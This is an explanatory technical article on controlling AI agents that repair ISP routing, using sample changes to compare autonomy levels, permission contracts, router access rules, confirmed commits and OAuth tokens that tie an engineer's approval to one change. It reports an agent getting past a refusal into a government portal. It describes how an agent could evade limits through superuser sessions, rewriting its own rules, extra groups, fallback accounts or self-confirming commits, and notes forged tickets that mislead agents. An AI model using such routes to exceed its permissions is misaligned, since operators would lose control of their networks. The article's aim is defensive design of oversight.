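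The word "both" in the decision column at Level 3 could therefore describe several arrangements. The agent might propose a change and wait for approval, or it might make the change while an engineer watches and can stop it. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator worried about a bad routing change. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* explicitly lets the scenario determine how people and the system share a task.

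At Level 4, the engineer might only have set a goal, such as keeping packet loss on customer traffic below 0.1%. The system turns the goal into its own rules for handling faults. It may detect the rising error count before any alarm goes off, find the cause, choose Change A, carry it out and check that packet loss has fallen. A technician still has to replace the transceiver. TM Forum wants one visit to be enough at Level 4, with an AI assistant guiding the technician. At Level 5, it in principle leaves the visits to robots.

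### Why a level does not settle Changes A, B and C

At Level 2, people still make every decision but the system carries out the changes, so it needs an account that can alter the configuration of the routers it repairs. If the operator has given that account full rights on every router, the system could also delete the export filter on R2. The operator's procedures would still require an engineer to choose the change, but the router would not enforce that rule.

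At Level 4, the system makes the decisions, but TM Forum's target for fault management still includes a manual review of "high-risk" commands. The target's description does not list these commands, so an operator could require the review for Change C alone, all three sample changes, or none.

The target also calls for automatic handling of at least 90% of the types of fault in scope. Two operators could each meet it by automating 18 of 20 types, yet give their agents different authority. One might reserve for its engineers the two types that call for session resets and filter edits, so its agent could make Change A but not B or C. The other might reserve two minor types, and its agent could make all three changes. The percentage gives equal weight to a fault that affects one customer and a fault whose repair could leak another company's routes.

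An operator's score also depends on much besides decision-making. TM Forum's assessment is a questionnaire that weights questions about each of the five activities. In the published sample, which concerns faults in the radio network, one question, weighted at 5%, covers how automatically the system collects data. An operator could therefore raise its score by automating more of its data collection, without giving any system new authority over a router.

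TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* (2023) lets operators score a whole network or just part of one, and they normally choose one type of work in one part, such as fault management in the radio network. All three sample changes could be repairs within a single assessment. The transceiver fault calls for Change A, a stuck session calls for Change B, and a connection to AS 64497 that drops packets might call for Change C. All three would then have the same level, even though Change C can do far more damage.

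An autonomy level is still useful for planning because it helps an operator see which tasks its staff do by hand and where automation might save time. To set an agent's permissions, the operator needs a separate set of decision-authority levels, because it has to name specific actions and attach a condition to each.

### Where operators stand

Most published levels are self-assessments. In 2024, two dozen operators used TM Forum's questionnaire to score their fault management in the radio network and in the mobile core, the systems that manage subscribers and connect their phones to other networks. TM Forum revised the questions after the first round because the scores weren't comparable. In the second round, scores averaged 2.8 for the radio network and 2.5 for the core. TM Forum called these levels relatively low, since some of the operators had committed to reaching Level 4 by 2025. The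 equipment makers Ericsson and Huawei helped develop the assessment, as did operators such as Orange and Telefónica.

Some operators also publish a single autonomy level for their whole network. China Mobile, for example, reported 3.2 for 2023. TM Forum cautioned that these figures aren't truly comparable between operators because it had not yet fully standardized the detailed scoring.

Later figures come from companies that sell to operators. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, which includes a comment from TM Forum, reports that 6% of operators run highly autonomous networks and projects that 22% will reach Level 4 within three years. A report on Nokia's website places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Like the 2024 scores, both suggest that Level 4 is uncommon, though neither independently measures a named operator in 2026. Vendors would have little reason to understate their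 customers' progress, although they might do so to sell more automation.

The 2024 assessments also left out IP networks, where routers and BGP operate, though TM Forum planned to add them later. Even an accurate score for radio faults would be poor evidence of how well an agent handles Changes A, B and C.

### A ladder written as contracts

The ladder that Bilal and colleagues propose in their survey is closer to what an operator needs for permissions. Besides the formula with three sets, they give a fuller version in which each rung is a contract with five parts:

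$$C_k = (T_k,\ R_k,\ G_k,\ U_k,\ B_k)$$

$T_k$ is the set of tools the agent may use, divided into tools for reading, proposing and executing. $R_k$ is the evidence it must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts, and $G_k$ is the set of gates it cannot bypass. $U_k$ covers rollout, rollback and audit, and $B_k$ sets budgets for cost, time, uncertainty and risk.

The scale has four levels. A copilot searches and summarises. An analyst also runs diagnostic queries and compares explanations. A planner–executor drafts changes and can apply some of them, and a closed-loop controller acts continuously within a narrow range of actions. An agent that makes Change A must be at least a planner–executor. The middle column of the table below describes that level in full, and the last column applies it to AS 64500 with invented limits.

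| Part of the contract | Planner–executor | Change A |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reading tools, tools that draft changes, and execution tools limited to approved safe actions | Read the OSPF map and link loads, draft the new cost, and set the cost at both ends of the link between R1 and R3 |
| Evidence | A log of tool calls and results, the proposed change, its preconditions, a risk estimate, and evidence for rollback | Error counts on the link, the old and new costs, confirmation that the other two links are up, predicted loads, and a management connection that does not use the failing link |
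| Gates | A check the agent cannot bypass, approvals, limits on the first trial, and triggers for rollback | A load check, an engineer's approval, a first trial at a cost of 20, and a return to 10 if any link exceeds 80% of its capacity |
| Rollout and audit | A staged rollout, a rollback plan, a signed change record, and a period of observation afterwards | A cost of 20, then 100; steps for restoring 10; a record that names the agent and the engineer; and 30 minutes of monitoring |
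| Budgets and success | No violation of the checked rules, a safe rollout, quick rollback if conditions worsen, and limits on risk and time | No overloaded link, the old cost back within one minute if needed, and a call to an engineer if the work takes over 20 minutes |

The agent has to change the cost at both ends of the link because each router uses the cost set on its own interface. If the agent changed only R1's setting, R3 would keep sending packets over the failing link.

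The load check can miss an overload if it covers only internal links. Suppose R3 sends 3 gigabits per second to R1 and 4 to R2, and each internal link can carry 10. After Change A, all 7 go to R2, which puts that link at 70% of capacity, under the 80% limit. But 2 of the 3 gigabits per second that used to go through R1 are bound for distant networks such as 192.0.2.0/24, and they now leave through R2's connection to AS 64497. If that connection can carry 5 gigabits per second and already carried 4 before the change, the additional 2 overload it.

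Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that even a sound check guarantees only the rules and the parts of the network that it models, and that it can fail if its information is out of date. Here the staged rollout provides another chance to catch the overload. The traffic for distant networks moves as soon as the cost reaches 20, so the agent would detect the overload at the first stage and restore the old cost. Customers would lose some packets in the meantime. A better gate would check every link that gains traffic, including the links to the providers.

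The survey specifies that when a gate refuses a change, the agent does not apply it, suggests safer alternatives and passes the case to a person, along with the evidence it has collected. For the overloaded connection, it might suggest waiting until traffic falls at night. The agent must also stop and hand the case over when it runs out of budget.

The same rung can lead to different decisions for the other two changes, which a single autonomy level could not do. Rollback would not protect against the harm from Change B, so the operator might leave session resets off the list of approved safe actions or first require evidence of a working second route. The operator cannot stage Change C, so the contract, read strictly, would let the agent draft the change but require an engineer to apply it.

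Bilal and colleagues do not specify which actions are safe, so the operator still has to decide. Arrcus, a maker of routing software, makes more specific distinctions using risk levels, and Microsoft does so using access tiers.

The contract is also a proposal. Bilal and colleagues describe it as a template for design and reporting, and they don't claim that every part has been tested at every rung. They found 13 operational systems that researchers or companies had evaluated with language-model agents. One was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner–executors. Four of the planner–executors carried out limited actions, mostly in test environments. No evaluation covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, applying it and rolling it back. For the top rung, they found no independently assured system with broad closed-loop control.

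### Proving that an agent kept to its limits

After the agent has made Change A, the operator should be able to show that it followed the contract. Bilal and colleagues define compliance as a test on the record of the agent's work. The record must include the required evidence and stay within the budgets. Every change the agent applied must have passed its gate, and the rollout, rollback and audit must have followed the agreed rules. If the record shows that the agent raised the cost straight from 10 to 100, it broke the contract even if no link was overloaded.

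TM Forum has begun to address the same problem through certification. In October 2026 it announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with the consultancy Accenture and ten founding operators, with support from ServiceNow and Amazon Web Services. According to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, the scheme has its own trust levels and covers policy, people, process and platform controls. Operators must produce evidence of how they apply the controls and how well the controls work.

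Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, separates trust from the older autonomy scale: "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." He wants an operator to be able to establish which agent acted, what it changed, what instructions it had received and whether it stayed within its permissions. Logs may not be enough. A log on R2 might show that an agent removed 203.0.113.0/24 from the export filter at 02:14. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would also need the alarm that started the work, the data the agent had read, the model and instructions in use at the time, and the approval.

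The certification responds to a gap that TM Forum found in a survey with IBM's Institute for Business Value, in which 72% of operators believed their AI capabilities were trustworthy but only 14% could produce evidence. TelecomTV also points to recent incidents in which agents took unexpected actions. In one, an AI system got into an Australian government portal after the portal had refused its first request. The equivalent on a router would be an agent that is refused permission for Change C and then finds another account that can make it. A certificate based on written policies would offer little protection against that, so the certification's value largely depends on how closely assessors examine the platform controls.

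TM Forum tested controls at a hackathon in Dallas, where more than 200 developers in 40 teams worked in a simulated telecom network. The winning team, from the IT company Infosys, built a system that stopped autonomous operations when they exceeded preset limits and passed the decision to a person. Another team's tool searched audit data for suspicious agent behaviour. The event showed that developers can build such controls quickly, but a simulation without paying customers is a weak test of whether the limits are set correctly. The certification is also too new to have a track record, and some of its backers sell products and services that operators could use to obtain it.

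Operators' public reservations are mostly about security. Jeremy Legg, AT&T's group chief technology officer, warned that AI agents and outside software suppliers could create risks that extend beyond one company's network and that AT&T cannot solve alone. His counterpart at T-Mobile US, John Saw, said the company was investing more in how it monitors and reacts to AI, and neither executive called for a halt to automation.

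Telenor's global business security officer, Terje Jensen, also thinks operators should adapt their plans as new information emerges. Telenor has tested advanced AI models on software and found that they can identify vulnerabilities, though not all of these are critical or exploitable. It is asking suppliers to report vulnerabilities before a patch is ready, so that it can take other precautions such as activating firewalls. Telenor is also reviewing its plans for keeping services running in a crisis, because Jensen expects the models could create kinds of emergency that existing plans don't cover.

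## What a router can enforce

A contract limits an agent only if some system refuses requests that break it. Routers can refuse some of these requests. A router checks each request from an account against a list of rules, then accepts or rejects it. The agent's reasons do not affect the decision, so a request from an agent misled by a forged trouble ticket gets the same result as an identical request from an agent that diagnosed the fault correctly.

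### Operations and paths

Many operators configure routers through NETCONF, a protocol for installing, changing and deleting the configuration of network devices (Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, 2011, *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*). An engineer's software or an agent's tool connects to the router and sends requests called operations. The `get-config` operation reads the configuration, `edit-config` changes it, and `commit` puts a prepared change into effect. A related protocol, RESTCONF, carries similar requests over HTTP.

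The settings form a tree, and a modelling language called YANG describes its branches and the values that each setting accepts. Every setting therefore has a path, much like a file on a computer. In a simplified model, the cost of the link between R1 and R3 could have this path on both routers:

`/ospf/interface[name='r1-r3']/cost`

On R2, the entry that allows the operator's addresses to go to AS 64497 could have this one:

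`/bgp/export-filter[name='to-64497']/prefix[.='203.0.113.0/24']`

Real paths are longer and differ between vendors, but they have the same form. Because each setting has a path, an operator can write a rule about one setting on one link.

### Groups, rules and defaults

*Network Configuration Access Control Model* (Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018) defines NACM, the standard access rules for NETCONF and RESTCONF. The router takes the username from the login and looks up the user's groups. Each list of rules applies to one or more groups. A rule can cover a whole YANG module, an operation, a type of notification, or a path and everything below it. It permits or denies specified kinds of access (create, read, update, delete or execute).

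The router goes through the lists in order and follows the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, it uses a default.

| Access | Default | Effect on a new agent account |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Permit | The agent can read almost the whole configuration |
| Write (create, update, delete) | Deny | The agent cannot change any setting |
| Execute | Permit | The agent can run most operations, but cannot end another user's session or delete a stored configuration |

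A YANG model can also tag a setting or operation as sensitive, which blocks access unless a rule grants it.

An edit has to pass two checks. The account must have permission to run `edit-config` and permission to make that kind of change to each setting the edit would alter. A new account passes the first check but fails the second, because the defaults allow execute access and deny write access.

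The router rejects a forbidden edit with an "access-denied" error, but it silently omits forbidden settings from its reply to a read request. An agent without read access to R2's export filters would receive a configuration that seems to have none, and it might try to repair a fault that does not exist. It is therefore safer to let the agent read the filters it must not change.

### A rule set that permits Change A and refuses Change C

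Suppose AS 64500 gives its repair agent an account, puts the account in a group of its own, and loads the same two rules for that group on all three routers.

| Order | Name | Covers | Access | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link cost | `/ospf/interface[name='r1-r3']/cost` | Update | Permit |
| 2 | No other edits | All settings | Create, update, delete | Deny |

For Change A, the agent asks R1 to change the cost from 10 to 100. The "link cost" rule matches, and R1 accepts the edit. The agent then makes the same edit on R3, which also accepts it. If the agent tried to raise the cost of the link between R2 and R3, both routers would refuse, because the path in the rule names a different link.

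For Change C, the agent asks R2 to delete 203.0.113.0/24 from the export filter. The path doesn't match the "link cost" rule, so R2 goes on to the "no other edits" rule and returns an error without changing the filter.

The default already denies writes, but the "no other edits" rule protects the operator if somebody later changes the default or adds a list further down that permits edits for every group. The order of the two rules also matters, because if they were swapped, "no other edits" would match first and the routers would reject Change A.

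The permission to update also may not cover every change to a cost. If nobody had entered a cost and the routers were using a built-in value, setting the cost could count as creating a setting, which the rules forbid. An operator should therefore test the permitted change and its reversal before relying on the rules.

If the operator later decides to trust its agent with Change C, it can add a rule above "no other edits" that permits deleting that one prefix. Bierman and Bjorklund define a path as covering the named setting and everything below it in the tree. The filter is above the prefix, so R2 would let the agent delete the prefix but not the filter. This matters because deleting the whole filter leaks another company's routes on a router with the older default.

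But a router doesn't check permissions for settings deleted as a side effect of an allowed edit. If a YANG model removed a filter along with its last entry, and that entry was 203.0.113.0/24, deleting it would also remove the filter, and no rule would prevent this. An operator can find out whether this happens only by testing its own equipment.

### Change B slips through the default

Change B is an operation rather than a change to a setting, so it falls under execute, which the default permits. With the two rules above, the agent cannot change any filter entry but may be able to reset any BGP session on the three routers. An operator that remembers only that NACM denies changes by default could easily miss this.

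The router's YANG model determines how narrowly the operator can limit the agent's power to reset sessions. In some models, a reset is an operation that takes the neighbour's address as a parameter. An access rule can name the operation but not the parameter, so the agent can reset every session or none. In other models, the reset is an action attached to a particular neighbour in the tree. The operator can then permit the reset for AS 64496 and deny it for every other neighbour, but the agent also needs read access to the settings above the action in the tree. Bierman and Bjorklund give a similar example, in which an action resets one network interface.

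The agent could also close a session by switching the neighbour off and on again in the configuration, but the "no other edits" rule would stop both edits. The rules can therefore forbid an edit while permitting an operation that interrupts traffic in the same way.

A more cautious operator would end the agent's list with a rule that denies all operations, and put rules above it that permit the few the agent needs, including `get-config`, `edit-config` and `commit`. That takes more work, but it also blocks any new operations that a software upgrade adds to the router. The default would make most of them available to the agent at once.

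### Accounts and rules that defeat the restrictions

NACM allows for a recovery session, which bypasses every rule so that an administrator can repair a broken rule set. In YumaWorks' NETCONF server, this session uses a superuser account, which the company's *Access Control* advises against using in normal operation. NACM does not restrict an agent that logs in with such an account.

An overly broad permission can have nearly the same effect. If the operator grants its agent write access to everything, perhaps to get a trial running, the agent can also rewrite its own rules, because they are part of the router's configuration. The data model tags the rules as sensitive, but the router checks that tag only if no rule has matched.

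Group membership can expand an agent's permissions as well. An account can belong to several groups, and by default the router also accepts group names from an outside login server. If someone adds the agent to the engineers' group on that server, and the engineers' list comes first on the router, the agent gets the engineers' permissions.

The router counts the requests it refuses, and a sudden rise could mean an agent is trying one forbidden change after another. But the standard counters cover the whole router, so an operator would need the router's logs to find the account responsible.

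### Policies that name a certificate

OpenConfig, a group of network operators that publishes configuration models for equipment from different vendors, has an alternative to NETCONF. Its *gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI)* describes a service for configuring routers and collecting data from them, in which each setting also has a path. A companion set of services, gNSI, controls who may use gNMI.

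A gNSI policy can identify an agent by a name in its certificate, such as `spiffe://as64500.example/agent/repair`. The agent proves it holds this certificate when it connects, so the router needs no local account or shared password for it.

One gNSI service, Authz, controls which calls each caller may make. *gNSI.authz* (2024), the service's documentation, describes a policy in which the router checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and refuses any call that matches neither. AS 64500 could let its agent use Get, which reads data, and Set, which changes it. But Changes A and C both use Set, so Authz can't permit one and refuse the other. If resets have their own call, Authz can withhold it from the agent, but it can't treat one session differently from another.

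Another service, Pathz, can distinguish the two edits because its rules specify a configuration path and either read or write access. The test plan in OpenConfig's *Pathz* includes a policy that lets administrators write to network interfaces but stops one administrator from writing to a particular port. The more specific rule applies, regardless of the order of the rules. The plan lists expected results, not results from actual routers, so it is evidence only of the design.

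What a router can enforce also depends on which equipment the operator chooses. Nokia lists Authz and a certificate service, but not Pathz, among the gNSI services that its SR Linux system supports. SR Linux uses separate role-based rules to control access to paths.

These differences make it risky to copy a policy from one system to another. Suppose one rule denies writes to all agents and another permits the repair agent to change one routing metric. NACM follows whichever rule comes first, and Pathz follows the more specific rule. A system that checked its deny rules first, as Authz does for calls, would always refuse the repair agent's change.

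The starting points also differ. A new router with Authz allows every call until the operator installs a policy, then refuses everything the policy does not allow. The whole device has only one policy, so if the operator uploaded one that mentioned only the agent, the operator's engineers would lose access to these services.

gNSI has a safeguard against this kind of mistake. After uploading a policy, the operator can use a call named Probe to ask whether a given caller could make a given request, without making the request. It might check that the agent cannot write to R2's export filter and that the engineers still can. If the connection closes before the operator finalizes the policy, the router returns to the old one.

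### Checking one command at a time

Many engineers still type commands instead of sending NETCONF requests, and an agent with a login can do the same. NACM doesn't cover the command line, which operators often control with the TACACS+ protocol. Before running a command, the router sends the username, the command and its arguments to a central server. The server allows or denies the command, usually by comparing it with patterns the operator has written.

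The server receives the text of the command, so unlike NACM, it can use a pattern to allow `ip ospf cost 100` and reject `ip ospf cost 1`, or to allow a reset of one neighbour and reject a command that resets them all.

But the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. On many routers, an engineer first opens the settings for one interface and then types the new cost, so the command that sets the cost doesn't name the link. The server therefore has to control which interfaces' settings the agent can open. Change C is harder still, because the agent could stop R2 from filtering its announcements by deleting the filter, detaching it from the neighbour, or replacing it with one that accepts everything. A list of forbidden commands would have to cover every way of doing this, so listing the few commands the agent may use is safer.

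The central server gives the operator one place to change permissions and keep records, but the router has to be able to reach it. Operators usually set a fallback for when the router can't. If the fallback is a local account with full rights, an outage could remove the agent's limits just when the agent is trying to repair the network.

| Mechanism | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
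| NACM | Can permit one link, at any cost | Can permit one session only if the reset is attached to a neighbour | Can permit removal of one entry but not of the filter |
| gNSI Authz | Can't separate it from Change C | Can permit or refuse a separate reset call | Can't separate it from Change A |
| gNSI Pathz | Can permit one link, at any cost | Doesn't cover resets | Can limit edits to one entry |
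| TACACS+ | Can check the cost, but the command may not name the link | Can check the neighbour's address | Can check the wording, but other commands may have the same effect |

### A change that reverses itself

All these controls determine whether the router accepts a change. The confirmed commit, which Enns and colleagues define for NETCONF, handles accepted changes that turn out badly. The router applies the change for a limited time and then reverses it unless it receives a second commit.

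Suppose the operator has allowed its agent to make Change C. The agent runs in a cloud data centre outside AS 64500 and reaches R2 over the internet, at an address in 203.0.113.0/24. The session between R1 and AS 64496 has failed, and the agent hasn't detected the failure.

1. The agent locks the configuration so that nobody else can edit it in the meantime.
2. It removes 203.0.113.0/24 from the filter in the candidate configuration, a working copy that doesn't affect traffic.
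3. It sends a confirmed commit with a limit of 120 seconds. (The default is 600 seconds, or ten minutes.) R2 applies the new filter, starts the timer and withdraws the prefix from AS 64497.
4. The rest of the internet now has no route to AS 64500. The agent loses its connection and can't send the second commit.
5. When the timer runs out, or earlier if R2 detects that the agent's session has ended, R2 restores the old filter and announces the prefix again. The agent can reconnect once the route has spread.

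With an ordinary commit, someone would have had to reach R2 another way, just as Facebook's engineers had to travel to the company's data centres in 2021. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the automatic reversal as a way to restore access after a change cuts it off.

The lock in step 1 protects other people's work. Without it, an engineer could commit an urgent fix to R2 during those 120 seconds, and the reversal could remove her fix along with the agent's change.

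The timer helps only if the second commit depends on a useful check. An agent that confirms as soon as it can reconnect has shown only that it can reach the router, not that customers can use the network. During Cloudflare's leak in January 2026, operators could still log in to the Miami router, so automation that checked only its own connection would have confirmed the faulty policy. The timer also has to be short enough. At Rogers, the core routers began to fail within two minutes, so a ten-minute timer would have restored the filter too late, and restoring it would not have restarted the routers that had crashed.

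NACM can't reserve the second commit for a human approver, because a rule that permits `commit` permits both the confirmed commit and the commit that confirms it. The agent can attach a token to its confirmed commit, which keeps the change in place if the session ends and lets anyone with the token confirm from another session. An engineer could then inspect the result and confirm it, but the agent chose the token and can confirm the change itself. The agent can also keep an unconfirmed change in place indefinitely by sending another confirmed commit before each timeout, which restarts the timer.

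Each router also runs its own timer. Suppose the agent makes Change A with confirmed commits on R1 and R3, confirms it on R1, and then crashes. R1 keeps the cost of 100 while R3 returns to 10, so R3 goes on sending packets over the failing link.

### What a reversal leaves behind

A confirmed commit restores the configuration of one router. This is most of what the operator needs for Change A, since OSPF then floods the old cost and traffic returns to the link. It does nothing for Change B, which leaves no altered configuration to restore.

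The timer can't prevent a faulty Change C from leaking routes, but it limits how long R2 leaks them. R2 withdraws the routes when the timer runs out, though the withdrawal still has to spread through other networks.

### What the operator must decide above the router

The "link cost" rule lets the agent choose any cost the router accepts. A mistyped cost of 1 would give the path from R2 through R1 to R3 a total cost of 11, less than the direct link's 15, and would draw more traffic onto the failing link. YANG can restrict a setting to a range, but that range applies to every user of the router. NACM also doesn't limit how often an agent can make a change, so an agent allowed to change the cost once could do so five hundred times in an hour. A later proposal from Arrcus adds limits on values and rates.

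A router also checks each request without accounting for its effect on the rest of the network. When R2 checks permission for Change C, it doesn't verify that R1 still has a working session. R1 accepts a higher cost without checking whether R2's connection to AS 64497 can carry the extra traffic. Software that makes these checks needs current data from several routers and from the links to the providers.

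The request also doesn't include the purpose of the change. R2 would receive the same request whether an engineer had approved Change C under a ticket or a customer's message had tricked the agent into making it. NACM has a comment field for explaining a rule to administrators, but the router doesn't use it in its decision.

A system above the router can apply some of these conditions by changing the router's rules. For just-in-time elevation, it could add the agent to a group that may edit one filter, then remove the agent twenty minutes later. The router applies the rules in force when it starts to process each request, so the removal takes effect even if the agent is still connected. This may not work for groups assigned by an outside login server, because the router receives those group names when the session begins.

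Engineers from Huawei, Cisco and Telefónica have drafted requirements that combine both layers. In *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents*, Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026) ask for limits on the individual settings and operations an agent may use, which NACM can largely provide. They also ask for maintenance windows, fresh data, human approval of certain operations, and a way to reduce an agent to read-only access when network conditions require it. A router could make an agent read-only by changing the agent's group, but another system would have to decide when.

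The upper layer can be a gateway between the agent and the routers. The agent has read-only access to the routers and sends each proposed change to the gateway, which checks the value, the predicted load and the approval before making the change with its own account. The agent must have no account that can write to the routers, or it could bypass the gateway. The routers still need their own rules, because otherwise a fault in the gateway could affect every setting.

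But if several agents use the gateway, the routers' rules must allow everything any of those agents may do. R2 would also log every change under the gateway's account, unless the gateway passed on the requesting agent's identity.

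## Credentials for an agent and the person it acts for

A gateway that makes changes for an agent must identify which agent sent the request, which engineer the agent is working for, and what that engineer agreed to. Credentials can carry most of this information.

Suppose the transceiver on R1 is failing again and the link between R1 and R3 is corrupting packets. Ana, an engineer at AS 64500, asks the repair agent to deal with it, and the agent chooses Change A. The agent and the gateway both connect to the network at R3. The operator's identity server issues all the credentials.

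### The agent's own identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used framework for identifying running programs. Under SPIFFE, the repair agent has a name such as `spiffe://as64500.example/agent/repair`. Here `as64500.example` is the trust domain, which covers the operator's own systems, and `/agent/repair` identifies the program within it.

Any program could claim that name, so the agent also needs a credential. When the agent starts at 14:00, SPIFFE software checks where it is running and how the operator deployed it. If the results satisfy the operator's policy, the agent receives a certificate that ties its name to a cryptographic key. It can prove its identity by signing with that key. The certificate expires at 15:00, and the agent automatically fetches a new one before then.

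*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, or working paper, submitted to the IETF, applies SPIFFE and other existing standards to AI agents. It requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and recommends short-lived credentials, because a stolen credential soon stops working. It advises against static API keys, the long-lived codes that many programs use as passwords. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, and the key doesn't show who is using it.

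The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credential. An agent is an ordinary program that calls a model, and only the program should hold the key. A forged trouble ticket then can't make the model reveal the key, but it can still lead the model to choose a bad change, which the program would sign as usual.

### From Ana's request to one permitted change

The remaining steps use OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a person give an application limited access without sharing their password. The application receives a token and presents it to the system it needs to access, in this case the gateway.

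1. At 14:02, Ana signs in to the identity server and allows the agent to read router data on her behalf.
2. At 14:06, the agent has found the failing transceiver. It asks the identity server for permission to raise the cost of the link from 10 to 100 at both ends.
3. The operator requires approval for every change, so the identity server sends this one to Ana's phone. She approves it at 14:09.
4. The agent exchanges Ana's authorization, together with proof of its own identity, for a single token that lasts five minutes.
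5. At 14:10, the agent sends the token and the change to the gateway, which checks both and sets the new cost on R1 and R3.

OAuth permissions are often broad. One labelled "write routing settings", for example, would cover all of Changes A and C. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a field called `authorization_details` for more precise permissions. AS 64500 can use it to specify one link and one value. The router's own access rules could limit the agent to one link but let it choose any cost, so the token restricts the agent to the specified cost.

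The field can hold any kind of permission, so the operator has to design its own format for a routing change. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the standard gives software no way to look up what a format means. Developers have to agree on it separately, so a gateway from one vendor may not be able to interpret a request from another vendor's agent.

To get Ana's approval, the agent can use CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), a protocol in which the server contacts the user on a separate device. The separate device matters because the agent controls its own chat window and could misreport a click there. Kasselman and colleagues say that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not sufficient authorization, and that the server has to turn it into a grant that other systems can verify. Ana could still approve the request without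 reading the message.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the exchange in step 4, which supports both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the gateway would receive a token that identified only Ana, as if she had made the request herself. With delegation, the token identifies Ana and the agent separately. Microsoft also uses a combined identity for its network agents.

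### What the token contains

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://id.as64500.example` | Identifies the server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `ana@as64500.example` | Identifies the engineer who delegated the work |
| `act.sub` | `spiffe://as64500.example/agent/repair` | Identifies the agent doing the work |
| `client_id` | `spiffe://as64500.example/agent/repair` | Identifies the application registered with the server |
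| `aud` | `https://gateway.as64500.example` | Restricts the token to the gateway |
| `exp` | 14:14 | Sets the time at which the token expires |
| `jti` | `7f3c91` | Gives the token a unique number for the logs |
| `cnf` | Fingerprint of the agent's key | Makes the token useless to a thief who lacks the key |
| `authorization_details` | Link `r1-r3`, routers R1 and R3, cost from 10 to 100 | Limits the token to one change |
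| `approval` | Fingerprint of what Ana approved | Ties the token to her approval |

The operator added the last field. The others come from existing standards, although a real token gives the time as a number of seconds and the permission as structured data.

In the example, `client_id` and `act.sub` contain the same name. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in `client_id`, which works if every agent has its own registration. If one registration covers ten agents, `client_id` can't show which of them asked for Change A. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness therefore uses `client_id` for the registered application and `act.sub` for the agent using Ana's authority. His proposal is an individual draft with no official standing.

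Shared credentials are a common problem. An August 2026 draft submitted to the IETF describes companies that run many agents under one credential, because the person who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the systems it will use. Those systems then can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

A similar problem arises when one agent passes work to another, such as when a diagnostic agent finds the fault and calls the repair agent. The token can list both agents, one nested inside the other, but the exchange standard has no common rules for checking that the list is complete, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). For now, an operator that depends on these lists would have to write its own rules.

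The sample token may also be too narrow. It permits only a cost of 100, so the agent can't try 20 first or return to 10 afterwards. It also expires after five minutes, while the operator may want to watch the links for 30. AS 64500 could issue a second token that lasts an hour and permits only a return to 10. The longer lifetime adds little risk, since the worst a thief could do with this token is put traffic back on the failing link.

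### Tying the approval to the change

Ana approved one edit on a network in a particular condition. If the gateway checks only that she approved "a cost change on R1", the agent could use her approval for a different edit or at a worse time. The gateway can prevent this by writing a four-part approval record before the identity server contacts her.

| Part of the record | Change A |
|---|---|
| Edit ($\Delta$) | Cost of link `r1-r3` from 10 to 100, on R1 and R3 |
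| Starting configuration ($c_0$) | The OSPF costs on all three routers |
| Conditions ($P$) | The other two links are up, and no link would exceed 80% of its capacity after the change, including the links to both providers |
| Expiry ($t_{\text{exp}}$) | 14:14 |

The gateway then computes a fingerprint of the record:

$$a = H(\Delta,\ c_0,\ P,\ t_{\text{exp}})$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any amount of data into a short code. Altering the record in any way, even by one digit, produces a different code. After Ana approves, the identity server puts $a$ in the token. When the agent presents the token at time $t$, the gateway makes the change only if all four of these statements are true:

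$$H(\Delta,\ c_0,\ P,\ t_{\text{exp}}) = a, \qquad c_t = c_0, \qquad P(s_t)\ \text{holds}, \qquad t < t_{\text{exp}}$$

The first confirms that the edit and its terms are the ones Ana approved. The second compares the current configuration, $c_t$, with the one she saw. The third tests the conditions against the current state of the network, $s_t$, and the last checks the time.

The record contains conditions instead of a snapshot because link loads change every second. A fingerprint of the exact loads at 14:09 would never match one taken at 14:10, so the gateway would refuse every change.

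The gateway should also write the message on Ana's phone. If the agent wrote it, the agent could describe one edit and request another, and the fingerprint would still match. The message should show the resulting configuration as well as the changed lines, because at Cloudflare in January 2026 the dangerous condition was in a line nobody had edited.

Existing standards cover part of this design. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which work for a single transaction and become invalid if someone alters its details. They also describe signed proofs that tie an agent's identity to one message. Contributors to an IETF mailing list were still discussing in September 2026 how to bind an OAuth authorization to the specific arguments of an agent's tool call. An operator would still have to define the network conditions itself, because they depend on how its network works.

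### When the network changes after the approval

Suppose the agent sends Change A to the gateway at 14:13, four minutes after Ana approved it. The connection from R2 to AS 64497 can carry 5 gigabits per second. It was carrying 1.5 when she approved the change, which would have raised the load to 3.5, or 70% of capacity. Since then a customer has started a large backup, and the connection is already carrying 3.5. Change A would add 2, bringing the load to 5.5 and overloading the connection. The edit, the configuration and the expiry time are still in order, so only the load condition prevents the overload.

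A configuration change can also make an approved repair useless. Suppose another engineer has raised the cost of the link between R2 and R3 from 15 to 120. The detour from R1 to R3 then costs 130, so traffic stays on the failing link even if that link's cost is 100. A technician who believed the link was empty might unplug the transceiver, and customers would lose packets until OSPF converged. The gateway can detect the changed cost only if the starting configuration includes the costs on R2, a router that Change A doesn't edit.

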